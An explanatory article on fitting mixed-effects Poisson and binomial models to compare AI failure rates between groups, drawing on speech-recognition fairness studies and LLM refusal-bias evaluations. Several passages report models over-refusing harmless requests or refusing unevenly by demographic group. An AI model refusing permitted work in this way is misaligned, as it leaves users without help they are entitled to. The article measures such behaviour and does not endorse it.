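# Mixed-effects Poisson models for comparing AI safety failure rates between groups

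## Failure counts, clustering and random effects

A mixed-effects Poisson model is a regression model for counts of events that come in clusters. It estimates how much the event rate differs between groups, while accounting for the tendency of events from the same source to occur together. Speech recognition researchers use it to test whether a system makes more transcription errors for one group of speakers than for another, treating each speaker as a cluster. People who evaluate large language models face a similar question when a model refuses more often, or produces harmful text more often, on requests about one group of people. They have to judge whether the difference would hold on prompts outside the test.

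Several studies have found such differences. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared prompts in which users state their identity with prompts that only contain features of a dialect. Refusal rates differed between groups when users stated their identity, and dialect lowered refusal rates for every group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) instead compared the groups that harmful requests were about. Models generally refused requests about transgender women or transgender men more often than requests about men, and Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among the nationalities with the lowest refusal rates.

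If another team had written prompts for the same purpose, it would have got somewhat different failure rates. The size of that difference depends much more on the number of prompts than on the number of responses, so an analysis that only counts responses will understate the uncertainty in the rates.

### Failures, repeats and prompts

A failure is a response labelled as the unwanted outcome under study, either harmful output or a refusal of a harmless request. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both. On harmful requests without a system prompt, the model's harmless response rate was 94.67% (±0.73), which gives a failure rate of about 5.3%. On harmless requests made through the claude.ai website, it refused 0.34% (±0.06). The two kinds of failure need separate analyses because a refusal is a failure only when the request is harmless. In the study of selective refusal, the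 failure is compliance, so the groups with the lowest refusal rates have the most failures, leaving aside partial refusals.

Groups are the categories being compared, such as the stated race of the user, the dialect of the request, or the people a prompt is about. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Evaluators therefore often collect several responses, called repeats, from the same model to the same prompt under the same condition. The number of failures among these repeats is the prompt's failure count. If refusals count as failures, three refusals in ten repeats give a failure count of 3 and a failure rate of 0.3.

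A failure rate depends on whether the denominator counts prompts or responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a disclosure about Anthropic's older model Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not publish how many of those were harmful. Four in 328 is therefore a rate per prompt. A claim about deployment requires the rate per response, because users receive responses, and that rate can't be calculated from the disclosure.

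### Why responses to one prompt resemble each other

Every repeat of a prompt has the same subject and phrasing. If the phrasing is close to whatever triggers a refusal, it is close on all ten repeats.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives a good idea of how strongly responses to the same prompt resemble each other. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on small open models, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), so the runs are not strict repeats. On Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the prompts got the same label all 20 times. The model refused 83.1% of the time overall. If every prompt had had that same chance of refusal, independently on each run, the model would have refused only about 2.5% of the prompts all 20 times. Inconsistent labels were concentrated in particular topics. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label for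 89% of the copyright requests, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

A second response to a prompt gives less information than a first response to a new prompt. This is called clustering, and it occurs at more than one level. As Kaur points out, benchmark authors produce many prompts from one template or by paraphrase. Failures tend to occur together within such a family of prompts. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, which describes a modelling framework, has the same layers, with repeats nested within items and items within domains.

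### Distributions, links and intercepts

Suppose a prompt fails with probability $p$ on each of $K$ independent repeats. Its failure count $Y$ then follows the binomial distribution,

$$P(Y=y)=\binom{K}{y}p^{y}(1-p)^{K-y},$$

with mean $Kp$ and variance $Kp(1-p)$. The Poisson distribution describes counts with no fixed ceiling. It has a single parameter $\lambda$, which is both its mean and its variance:

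$$P(Y=y)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{y}}{y!}.$$

Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, brought the mixed-effects Poisson model to speech recognition. They chose the Poisson because a binomial count cannot exceed its number of trials, while a transcript can contain more errors than the speaker said words, since wrongly inserted words count as errors. They add that the Poisson approximates the binomial well when the rate is small. With ten repeats and $p=0.10$, the chance of no failures is 0.349 under the binomial and 0.368 under the Poisson. At $p=0.5$ the approximation is poor, with a variance of 2.5 under the binomial and 5 under the Poisson. A count of refusals among ten repeats cannot exceed ten, so the Poisson is convenient here but not necessary.

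The link function puts failure rates on a scale where a regression can add effects without producing impossible rates. The log link models $\log\lambda$, so an exponentiated coefficient is a rate ratio, the failure rate of one group divided by that of another. The logit link, usually used with the binomial, models $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and gives an odds ratio. People often misread odds ratios as rate ratios, but for failure rates of 0.15 and 0.10, the rate ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 1.59.

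Written for prompts in place of speakers, the model of Liu and colleagues becomes

$$Y_i \mid r_i \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_i),\qquad \log\lambda_i=\log K_i+\mu_{g(i)}+r_i,\qquad r_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $i$ is a prompt and $g(i)$ its group. The term $\log K_i$ is the offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, which turns the count into a rate per repeat, so that a prompt with 20 repeats does not look twice as bad as a prompt with 10. (Liu and colleagues use the number of words in the reference text.) The $\mu_{g}$ are fixed effects, one coefficient for each group, and the difference between two of them is the log of the rate ratio that the whole exercise is after.

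The random intercept $r_i$ raises or lowers the failure rate of prompt $i$. With $\sigma=1$, a prompt one standard deviation above the mean fails $e\approx 2.7$ times as often as a typical prompt in its group. Because the 200 individual values of $r_i$ are not of interest, the model treats them as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its variance, $\sigma^2$. The uncertainty of the group difference accounts for this variance. Liu and colleagues justify this approach for speech by noting that researchers want to learn about the population of speakers, not the particular people recorded. Adding a random slope also lets the group difference vary from cluster to cluster.

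The binomial version replaces the second equation with $\text{logit}(p_i)=\mu_{g(i)}+r_i$. Evaluators of language models already fit models of this kind. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt a random intercept, written `(1 | prompt_ID)` in R, because each prompt recurs across runs and test conditions.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an evaluator compares two groups, using 200 prompts per group and 10 repeats per prompt, for 4,000 responses in all. Each prompt belongs to only one group. The mean failure rate is 0.10. The failure probability varies across prompts with variance 0.04, and the average variance among responses to the same prompt is 0.05. These add up to 0.09, which is $0.10\times 0.90$, the variance of a single response scored 0 or 1.

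We would get exactly these figures if four in five prompts never failed and the rest failed half the time. This pattern is cruder than any real model's behavior, but it is easy to remember.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

$$\rho=\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.05}=0.44.$$

From it follows the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 gave the approximation for clusters of equal size $m$:

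$$\text{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho=1+9\times 0.44=5.$$

Each group's 2,000 responses carry as much information as 400 independent ones. The design effect is therefore 5, and standard errors grow by a factor of its square root, 2.24.

The variances give the same result directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Only the second part shrinks with more repeats. For one group, the variance of the failure rate is $(0.04+0.05/10)/200=0.000225$, so the standard error is 0.015. The gap between two groups has twice that variance and a standard error of 0.021. Treating all the responses as independent gives a variance of $0.09/2000$ for each group and a standard error of 0.0095 for the gap.

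| | Prompts as clusters | Responses as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 0.021 | 0.0095 |
| Smallest gap significant at the 5% level | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| Chance of a significant gap when none exists | 5% | 38% |

When the groups do not differ, a test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm one time in twenty. The last line shows that it raises one nearly two times in five with the pooled standard error.

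The crude pattern shows how false alarms arise. Both groups draw 200 prompts from a population in which a fifth are touchy, so each should get about 40 touchy prompts. Suppose that by chance one group gets 46 and the other 34. A split at least this uneven occurs in roughly one pair of draws in seven. The expected failure rates are then 0.115 and 0.085. This gap of 0.03 has a p-value of about 0.002 in the pooled analysis and about 0.16 in the correct one. Running more repeats would not help, because they would measure each set's failure rate more precisely without changing how many touchy prompts it contains.

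### Clustering in real evaluations

The invented example's intraclass correlation of 0.44 is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies which individuals language models name in their answers, reports a correlation of 0.258 within prompts. With 20 responses per prompt, that gives a design effect of 5.90, so 2,400 responses carry as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports higher correlations, between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, when a language model rated the same item ten times. Those ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. No matter how many repeats are added, a cluster never carries more information than $1/\rho$ independent observations. In the invented example this limit is 2.25, and ten repeats already give 2. An unlimited number of repeats would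 reduce the standard error of the gap from 0.021 to 0.020.

Small correlations also increase the variance substantially when clusters are large. Kaur calculates that prompt families of 25 with a within-family correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. Miller compared standard errors with and without clustering on real evaluations. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large.

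The clusters that matter are not always obvious. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 141 prompts about biological research to 19 models, five times each, and found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval was 14.6 to 30.3 when responses were clustered by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 when they were clustered by model. Every model received the same prompts, but each model has only one provider, so a comparison of providers depends on a small sample of models. In the invented example, prompts take the place of those models because each prompt belongs to only one group.

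Accounting for clustering can weaken or overturn a published result. *GSM-Symbolic* reported that accuracy fell consistently across 25 language models on a test built by changing the names and numbers in 100 school mathematics problems. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of those models and fitted a binomial model with a random intercept for each problem template. Only eight of the 20 individually showed a significant change. The other twelve may also have been affected, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a change. Długosz and colleagues connect the original error to the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" described by the psychologist Herbert Clark in 1973, in which researchers test a particular set of words or sentences and then generalise as if any other set would have given the same result.

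Since Clark, the remedy has been to treat the sentences as a random sample from a larger population. Miller supposes that test questions come from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, which needs wider intervals. For speakers, that wider universe exists, and a researcher can go and record more of them. Prompts usually come from a template, another language model, or a few authors with a purpose. It is much less clear that they are exchangeable, meaning that one could shuffle their labels without changing what to expect of them. A random intercept represents chance variation among sampled clusters,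 and it is unclear what it represents when the clusters are prompts that somebody wrote.

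## How speech-recognition studies compare groups of speakers

Speech-recognition studies usually measure the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, deletes or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Researchers used to compute this rate for each group and compare the results. Liu and colleagues begin with a well-known study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020), which found average error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers across five commercial systems. Comparing rates alone doesn't show whether the groups also differ in age or gender, or whether accent or word choice causes the errors. It also doesn't account for the correlation between errors from the same speaker.

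### The full model

The unit of analysis is the utterance, one recorded sentence or command. Suppose utterance $j$ of speaker $i$ has $N_{ij}$ words in its correct transcript and the system makes $C_{ij}$ errors on it. The model is

$$r_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad C_{ij}\mid\lambda_{ij}\sim\text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}),$$

$$\log\lambda_{ij}=\mu_{g(i)}+\beta^{\top}x_{ij}+r_i+\log N_{ij}.$$

This is the model already given for prompts, except for the covariates. Here $g(i)$ is the speaker's group. The offset is the log of the word count, and all of a speaker's utterances share one random intercept $r_i$. The vector $x_{ij}$ holds covariates, such as the speaker's age, and $\beta$ holds their coefficients.

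Fitting the model by maximum likelihood requires averaging over every value that each $r_i$ could take. This integral has no exact solution, so Liu and colleagues approximate it numerically. They then use a likelihood ratio test to compare the fit with and without the group term.

The covariates can also describe what the speaker said. Liu and colleagues add a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the wording of the transcript. They attribute any remaining gap between groups to how people sound.

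Liu and colleagues chose the Poisson distribution because errors can outnumber the words spoken, whereas a binomial count cannot exceed the number of words. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed a ten-word sentence about an officer named Boyd as "the 1st day of" over and over.

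The same example fits the Poisson model poorly, because the model assumes that errors occur independently once we know the speaker's rate, and the words in a loop all come from one failure. On 511 utterances in Indian-accented English, Whisper-large-v3 inserted 495 words, and 43% of them were in loops. A speaker intercept can't account for this clumping, because the clumps occur within single utterances.

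*Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) has since split the error count into two parts. It models insertions with a Poisson distribution, as before, but uses a binomial for deletions and substitutions because they cannot outnumber the words in the transcript. Both parts share the speaker's intercept.

### Two simulations with no true difference

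Liu and colleagues tested the approach on synthetic data in which both groups had the same underlying error rate, so any significant result was a false alarm. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

One simulation tested confounding by varying how common a nuisance factor was in each of two groups. The factor raised an utterance's expected errors by about 11%. The baseline method computed the ratio of the groups' error rates and a bootstrap interval, found by recomputing the ratio on many random resamples of the utterances. It raised false alarms 4.9% of the time when the factor affected half the utterances in each group, 12.1% when it affected 60% in one group and 40% in the other, 29.8% at 70% and 30%, and 83.3% at 90% and 10%. A Poisson regression with the factor as a covariate had a false-alarm rate between 4.7% and 5.8% throughout.

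At 90% against 10%, the groups' error rates really differ by about 8%, so a larger sample would only make the baseline's wrong conclusion more certain. The regression succeeds because the data include the nuisance factor.

The other simulation concerned speakers. Each group had 5,000 ten-word utterances, divided equally among 100 or 500 speakers, with a typical error rate of 5%. The speakers' intercepts had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4. The last two columns give the false-alarm rates that Liu and colleagues obtained, and the columns before them come from a calculation explained below.

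| Speakers per group | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Variance-to-mean ratio | Predicted false alarms | Baseline | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 7% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 16% | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 17% | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 41% | 42.6% | 5.2% |

Both methods estimated the ratio correctly on average. The baseline failed because its intervals were too narrow, and we can work out by how much.

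Let $m$ be the mean number of errors per speaker, added up over all of that speaker's utterances. For a speaker with a known intercept, the total is Poisson, so its variance equals its mean. Averaged over speakers, this contributes $m$ to the variance. The expected total also differs from speaker to speaker in proportion to $e^{r_i}$, which contributes $m^2(e^{\sigma^2}-1)$. Dividing the sum by $m$ gives the variance-to-mean ratio

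$$V=1+m\,(e^{\sigma^2}-1).$$

With 100 speakers, each contributes 50 utterances, or 500 words. At $\sigma=0.4$, the average speaker's words contain 27.1 errors. This is slightly more than 5% of 500 because the exponential raises high values more than it lowers low ones. Then $V=1+27.1\times0.174=5.7$.

The baseline resamples utterances one at a time. An utterance contains only about half an error on average, so the variance-to-mean ratio for single utterances is at most 1.09, and the resampling misses nearly all of the extra variance. This makes the standard error too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{5.7}=2.4$. A gap that seems to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is really 0.82 standard errors away, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The other three predictions are just as close to the simulated rates.

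The ratio $V$ has the same role as the design effect did for prompts and repeats. It grows with $m$, so recording the same speakers for longer makes the baseline worse. If those 100 speakers had each supplied 200 utterances, the false-alarm rate would have been about two in three.

Liu and colleagues generated the test data from the same equations they then fitted, which favoured the mixed model. The baseline was also weak. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, had already shown that resampling whole blocks of related utterances, such as all those from one speaker, corrects the intervals. In their hardest simulation, with strongly correlated blocks of 30 utterances, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 41.2% of the time, and the block version 95.9%. Most of the improvement in the table probably comes from treating the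 speaker as the unit, which does not require a Poisson or a normal distribution.

### Gender gaps on LibriSpeech

LibriSpeech is a public collection of audiobook readings with two standard test sets, Test-Clean and Test-Other. Liu and colleagues compared error rates for men and women on both test sets and on a private set of voice commands. The ratios below are men's error rate divided by women's, with 95% intervals.

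| Test set | Speakers | Baseline | Mixed model | Mixed model with sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Clean | 40 | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) |
| Test-Other | 33 | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) | 1.19 (0.87–1.64) |
| Voice commands | 95 | 1.08 (0.99–1.20) | 1.15 (0.78–1.72) | not reported |

Under the baseline, the system is significantly better for men on one LibriSpeech set and for women on the other. Under the mixed model, neither gap is significant. The estimates are almost the same, but the intervals are wider because they reflect the 40 and 33 speakers in the two sets rather than the nearly 3,000 utterances in each.

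We can roughly estimate from those interval widths how much real speakers differ. The standard deviation of the speaker intercepts is about 0.4 to 0.5 on LibriSpeech, close to the harsher setting in the simulation, and close to 1 for the voice commands. The voice command set also has 187 utterances per speaker, which helps explain why the mixed model's interval is more than four times as wide as the baseline's.

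Resampling speakers leads to the same conclusion without a regression. Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, measured a word error rate of 10.10% on Test-Other. The 95% interval was wider when they resampled speakers (8.40% to 12.20%) than when they resampled utterances (9.66% to 10.53%).

Liu's 2026 paper repeats the gender comparison with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. Men's error rate was again lower than women's on Test-Clean (a ratio of 0.72) and higher on Test-Other (1.16). Both gaps were significant in the regression without speaker intercepts. With speaker intercepts, the ratios were 0.78 (0.60 to 1.01) and 1.13 (0.88 to 1.45), and neither was significant. Qwen2-Audio is a very different system but reproduces the same contradictory pattern on the same recordings, which suggests that the pattern comes from the 73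 people recorded.

Liu concludes that speaker characteristics and wording drive these gaps more than gender does. I don't think the intervals support that, because an interval from 0.60 to 1.01 is compatible with men having 40% fewer errors. Forty speakers are too few to detect a moderate gender gap or rule one out.

### Fair-Speech

Meta built a larger test set for this purpose. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, released Fair-Speech, with 26,471 voice commands from 593 people in the United States who reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. The speakers answered broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, in their own words. (Ginjala and colleagues describe them as all reading the same sentences, which would rule out wording as a cause of any gap. That is a mistake.)

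Veliche and colleagues fitted the mixed-effects Poisson model to the errors of one of their four systems, which they trained on more than two million hours of social media video. Each of the selected ratios below is the second group's error rate divided by the first group's.

| Groups compared | Raw error rates (%) | Raw ratio | Model ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 3.82, 5.75 | 1.51 | 1.39 (1.26–1.53) |
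| Asian, Black | 4.21, 4.90 | 1.16 | 1.81 (1.55–2.11) |
| Black, Hispanic | 4.90, 5.09 | 1.04 | 0.54 (0.47–0.62) |
| First language English, other | 4.66, 4.71 | 1.01 | 0.82 (0.71–0.94) |
| Low income, medium | 4.95, 4.54 | 0.92 | 1.20 (1.08–1.33) |
| Medium income, affluent | 4.54, 3.07 | 0.68 | 0.72 (0.62–0.83) |
| Low income, affluent | 4.95, 3.07 | 0.62 | 1.14 (0.88–1.48) |

The published income ratios are inconsistent. The low-to-medium ratio multiplied by the medium-to-affluent ratio should equal the low-to-affluent ratio, but $1.20\times0.72=0.86$, and the published figure is 1.14. The age and ethnicity ratios are consistent in this way, apart from rounding. The last income ratio may be inverted, since $1/1.14=0.88$, which is close to 0.86.

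The other oddity is that medium-income speakers have a lower raw error rate than low-income speakers, but the model estimates their rate to be 20% higher, and the interval for the ratio excludes 1. The comparison of Black and Hispanic speakers reverses in the same way.

A reversal is not necessarily an error. The raw rate pools every word, while the model compares typical speakers, so a few low-income speakers with very high error rates could raise their group's raw rate without much changing the estimate for its typical speaker. Covariates could also have changed the ratios. The published equation includes a term for them, but Veliche and colleagues mention only the demographic group and the speaker when they describe how they fitted the model.

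Another possibility is that some rows come from a different system. In the other three systems, as in the model ratios, medium-income speakers have higher raw error rates than low-income speakers, and Black speakers have much higher rates than Hispanic speakers. But the age ratios fit the named system best. The dataset is public, so anyone who wants to rely on the income figures can refit the model.

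A more general problem is that the groups in Fair-Speech overlap unevenly, which causes the same kind of confounding as in the simulation. Many more of the recordings from Black speakers come from men than from women, and the reverse is true for Asian speakers. A speaker intercept widens the interval around the gender gap but doesn't separate the effect of gender from that of ethnicity.

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, reanalysed the dataset with three other recognisers. Speakers aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than every other age group, which the researchers found suspicious because voices change little in middle age. When they compared only speakers who matched on every other recorded trait, the age gap and the overall gap between men and women disappeared. Error rates were still higher for Black speakers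 and lower for White speakers.

Matching leaves few speakers in each cell, so failing to find a gender gap is weaker evidence than finding that the racial gap persists. Herron and colleagues also drop speakers whose error rates are more than three standard deviations from the mean. This makes the averages more stable, but it excludes some of the people for whom the system works worst, whom a fairness test should count.

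### A leaderboard built on the model

In *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025) used the regression to build a public ranking of speech-recognition systems. They run each system on a 10% sample of Fair-Speech, fit a mixed-effects Poisson model and convert the predicted error rates into a fairness score.

Their regression probably estimates the effect of transcript length, whereas the original regression by Liu and colleagues fixes it at 1. Their equation has the log of the error rate on the left and no offset, but their formula for predicted rates includes a coefficient for the log of transcript length.

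The scoring is a bigger problem because it doesn't reflect how far apart the best and worst groups are. Within each category, the group with the lowest predicted error rate gets 100 and the group with the highest gets 0. The category score is an average of the group scores, apparently weighted by each group's share of the data. For gender, the score is about 54 if women have the lower error rate and about 46 if men do, whether the gap is 1% or 50%.

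The size of the gap then affects the score only through the p-value. If $p$ is below 0.05, Rai and colleagues multiply the category score by $p/0.05$, so $p=0.01$ cuts the score by four-fifths. But when a gap is real, the p-value also shrinks as the sample grows, so the same system would score lower on the full dataset than on the 10% sample.

The final ranking combines fairness with accuracy, and Whisper-medium came first among five systems. Whisper-tiny had the best fairness score, 64.78 compared with Whisper-medium's 56.57, but its word error rate was four times as high.

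### Speaker effects in later studies

Later researchers have kept the speaker intercept more often than the Poisson distribution. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares ethnic groups using a linear model with a random intercept for each speaker. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) uses random intercepts for each speaker and each word, and in some models for each utterance. An utterance intercept is one way to account for errors that cluster within an utterance, which a speaker intercept misses.

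*Umm... With Transformers?* (2026), a study of hesitations in parliamentary speeches, also models a count with an offset, the log of the recording's duration. It replaces the Poisson with a negative binomial, which allows for more variance than the Poisson implies (overdispersion). It uses standard errors that allow for correlation within each speaker, instead of random intercepts for speakers.

Other studies still resample utterances. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the Whisper component of a speech system and tested it on Fair-Speech. After the first cut, the overall error rate improved slightly, but the rate for Black speakers rose by 0.9 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.009 from 2,000 resamples of utterances. Those speakers' 7,799 utterances came from only about 180 people. Testing both versions on the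 same recordings removes differences in how hard people are to transcribe in general, but not differences in how much the cut raises each person's error rate, so the p-value is probably too small.

### Speakers as draws from their groups

The number of speakers limits all of these analyses. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a gap of 10 percentage points takes about 35 speakers per group, if individual error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. That figure is for a two-sided test with 80% power; the one-sided test they describe would need 28. Fair-Speech has 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers and 22 Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders. Longer recordings from the same 17 people would help only a little.

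Counting speakers in this way makes sense only if they are plausibly a random sample of the groups they represent. No speech dataset quite meets that standard. According to the description of Meta's *speech fairness dataset*, a vendor collected the Fair-Speech recordings from paid participants and excluded people in Illinois, Washington and Texas. Where speakers live can greatly affect the results. Herron and colleagues point out that in Koenecke's data, Black speakers from Rochester had error rates comparable to white speakers', so a sample from that city alone would have shown hardly any racial gap.

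People belong to an age group and speak a first language whether or not a study records them, so a critic can name the groups a sample leaves out. Another vendor could recruit 180 more Black speakers, and $\sigma$ helps predict how far the estimated gap would then move.

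## Deciding which gap to measure and what was sampled

A random intercept for speakers depends on exchangeability. Formally, before seeing any results, we must give the intercepts the same joint distribution however we shuffle the speakers' labels:

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_n)=p(r_{\pi(1)},\dots,r_{\pi(n)})\quad\text{for every permutation }\pi.$$

Random sampling makes units exchangeable, but it isn't necessary. Units are also exchangeable if we know nothing about them that predicts which ones will fail more often. If we learn that speaker 12 is a small child, we can no longer treat that speaker as exchangeable with the adults. The usual fix is to add age as a covariate and treat speakers of the same age as exchangeable.

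Prompts are harder to treat this way because anyone can read them and guess which ones will cause trouble. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models ten prompts, 100 times each. All ten asked for uses of a plastic bottle. One told the model to adopt a creative persona, and another just added spelling mistakes. Nobody would expect those two to have the same effect on originality, but the analysis treats both intercepts as draws from one normal distribution. The estimated variance describes these ten prompts well enough, but it doesn't predict the effect of an eleventh, which depends on what kind of prompt somebody writes.

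### How prompt sets are made

An evaluator who wants more prompts has to repeat the process that produced the first set, and the usual steps in that process change what the set represents.

When a few people write the prompts, the population is all the prompts those people would have written with more time. If five authors write 40 prompts each, their habits create clusters, so the regression needs an intercept for each author as well as each prompt. With only one author, the data contain no information about how much another author's prompts would differ.

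Templates and paraphrases produce families of prompts that may add little variety. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how many brands language models recommend and calculated a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in average results that comes from differences between prompts rather than random variation between runs. With five runs, the coefficient was 0.96 across 250 distinct questions and 0.27 across five versions of a single question. The five versions gave such similar results that they count for little more than one question. This evidence is thin because the lower figure comes from 150 answers by one model and has an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Żatuchin is also affiliated with a company that sells a product using the method.

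The ten prompts in the study by Haase and colleagues were also versions of one request. They explained 36% of the variance in originality but 4% in the number of ideas, so how much the prompts in a family differ depends on the outcome. It is safer to assume exchangeability at two levels, between families and between the prompts within a family. The number of families then limits the analysis just as the number of speakers does.

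Removing near-duplicates can change the measured failure rate. Suppose a log has 1,000 requests, of which 600 are versions of one question that the model never fails on. The other 400 are all different, and the model fails on 10% of them. Users experience a failure rate of 4%, but the rate is almost 10% for the 401 prompts left after deduplication. It is reasonable to measure either the average over requests as people send them or the average over distinct requests. If people repeat themselves more when they ask about one group than another, deduplication also changes the gap between groups.

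Keeping prompts because an earlier model failed on them distorts the comparison most. In the invented population from earlier, touchy prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. Suppose a fifth of the candidate prompts about one group are touchy and a tenth of those about the other, so the failure rates are 0.10 and 0.05. The evaluator runs each candidate once, keeps it if it fails, and stops at 200 prompts per group. Every kept prompt is touchy, so both groups' prompts fail half the time when rerun, and the rate ratio falls from 2 to 1. Only the number of candidates tried still reflects the difference, at about 2,000 for the first group and 4,000 for the second.

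The same filter can create a gap. If the earlier model failed on even mild prompts about one group but only on severe prompts about a second group, the prompts that pass the filter will be more severe for the second group. A newer model that treats the groups identically will then fail more often on the second group's prompts. An analyst who receives only the filtered prompts can't detect either problem.

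### What carries the group label

In speech recognition, the group label belongs to the speaker, but in a language model test it can belong to several different things. The analyst has to count whichever of these has the label.

| Design | What differs between groups | Unit in the speaker's place |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about different groups | The whole prompt | The prompt, or the prompt family |
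| Wording added to a shared prompt | One phrase or sentence | The wording, plus the prompt if the gap varies between prompts |
| Translation or dialect version | The language of a shared request | The source prompt, plus the translator |
| Sampled user or persona | Who is asking | The user or persona |

Prompts about different groups form a nested design, because each prompt belongs to only one group. *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* (Chang and Lane, 2016) illustrates the risk with made-up ratings of desserts. Three people rate three flavours of ice cream, and three other people rate three different flavours of cake. In one version, ratings are consistent across flavours, with ice creams averaging 6.33, 6.33 and 6.00 and cakes 4.00, 4.00 and 4.33. In the other, they are erratic, with ice creams averaging 8.00, 5.33 and 5.33 and cakes 2.00, 2.33 and 8.00. Each person's average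 rating is the same in both versions, so a test on those averages gives $p=0.024$ both times. A mixed model that treats flavours as a random sample gives 0.024 for the consistent version and 0.384 for the erratic one. A different choice of three cakes could easily have reversed the erratic result.

Adding a phrase that identifies the user's group to a shared set of prompts creates a crossed design, in which every prompt runs under every group condition. An evaluator might put "I am a Black woman" or "I am a white woman" before the same 200 requests. This removes differences in how readily the requests fail from the comparison, but the gap between groups can still vary from one request to the next. Chang and Lane also made up ratings for this case, with the same three flavours in both desserts. Ice cream beat cake by 3.00, 3.33 and 1.67 points in one version, and by −1.33, 3.00 and 6.33 in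 the other. The average advantage is the same, but the mixed model gives $p=0.019$ for the steady gaps and 0.180 for the unsteady ones. A random slope for each prompt accounts for this variation in the gap.

The choice of wording also matters, because each wording belongs to only one group. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) discusses an equivalent problem. Psychologists often show participants photographs of African American and white people and draw conclusions about the two racial categories, but the result depends partly on whose photographs they chose. With one wording per group, an evaluator can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the wording, no matter how many prompts the wording accompanies.

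This problem doesn't arise when the evaluator wants to study the conditions themselves. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* compares the same prompts across search conditions, and a search setting doesn't represent a wider category the way a sentence represents a group of people.

Translations and dialect versions also share a source prompt, so we can estimate how much the gap varies from one source prompt to another. But translation changes every word, and a translator who habitually picks blunter terms will make the whole set more severe. If one translator or one set of rewriting rules produced every version, we can't distinguish that habit from an effect of the language. Having several people translate the same prompts independently would show how much the translator's choices matter.

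Sampling users comes closest to the speech studies. Each user belongs to a group and sends many requests, so the number of users matters just as the number of speakers does in those studies. Personas take the same place in the regression as users, but they have to be written. A thousand personas that a language model generated from one instruction may be no more varied than a single prompt family.

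### Unequal severity

Nested designs have another problem, which more prompts don't solve. Let the severity $s_i$ of prompt $i$ be the log of the failure rate it would have if it were about group A. Let $\delta$ be the language model's sensitivity to the group, meaning the change in the log failure rate when only the group changes from A to B. With $K_i$ repeats,

$$\log\lambda_i=\log K_i+s_i+\delta\,b_i,$$

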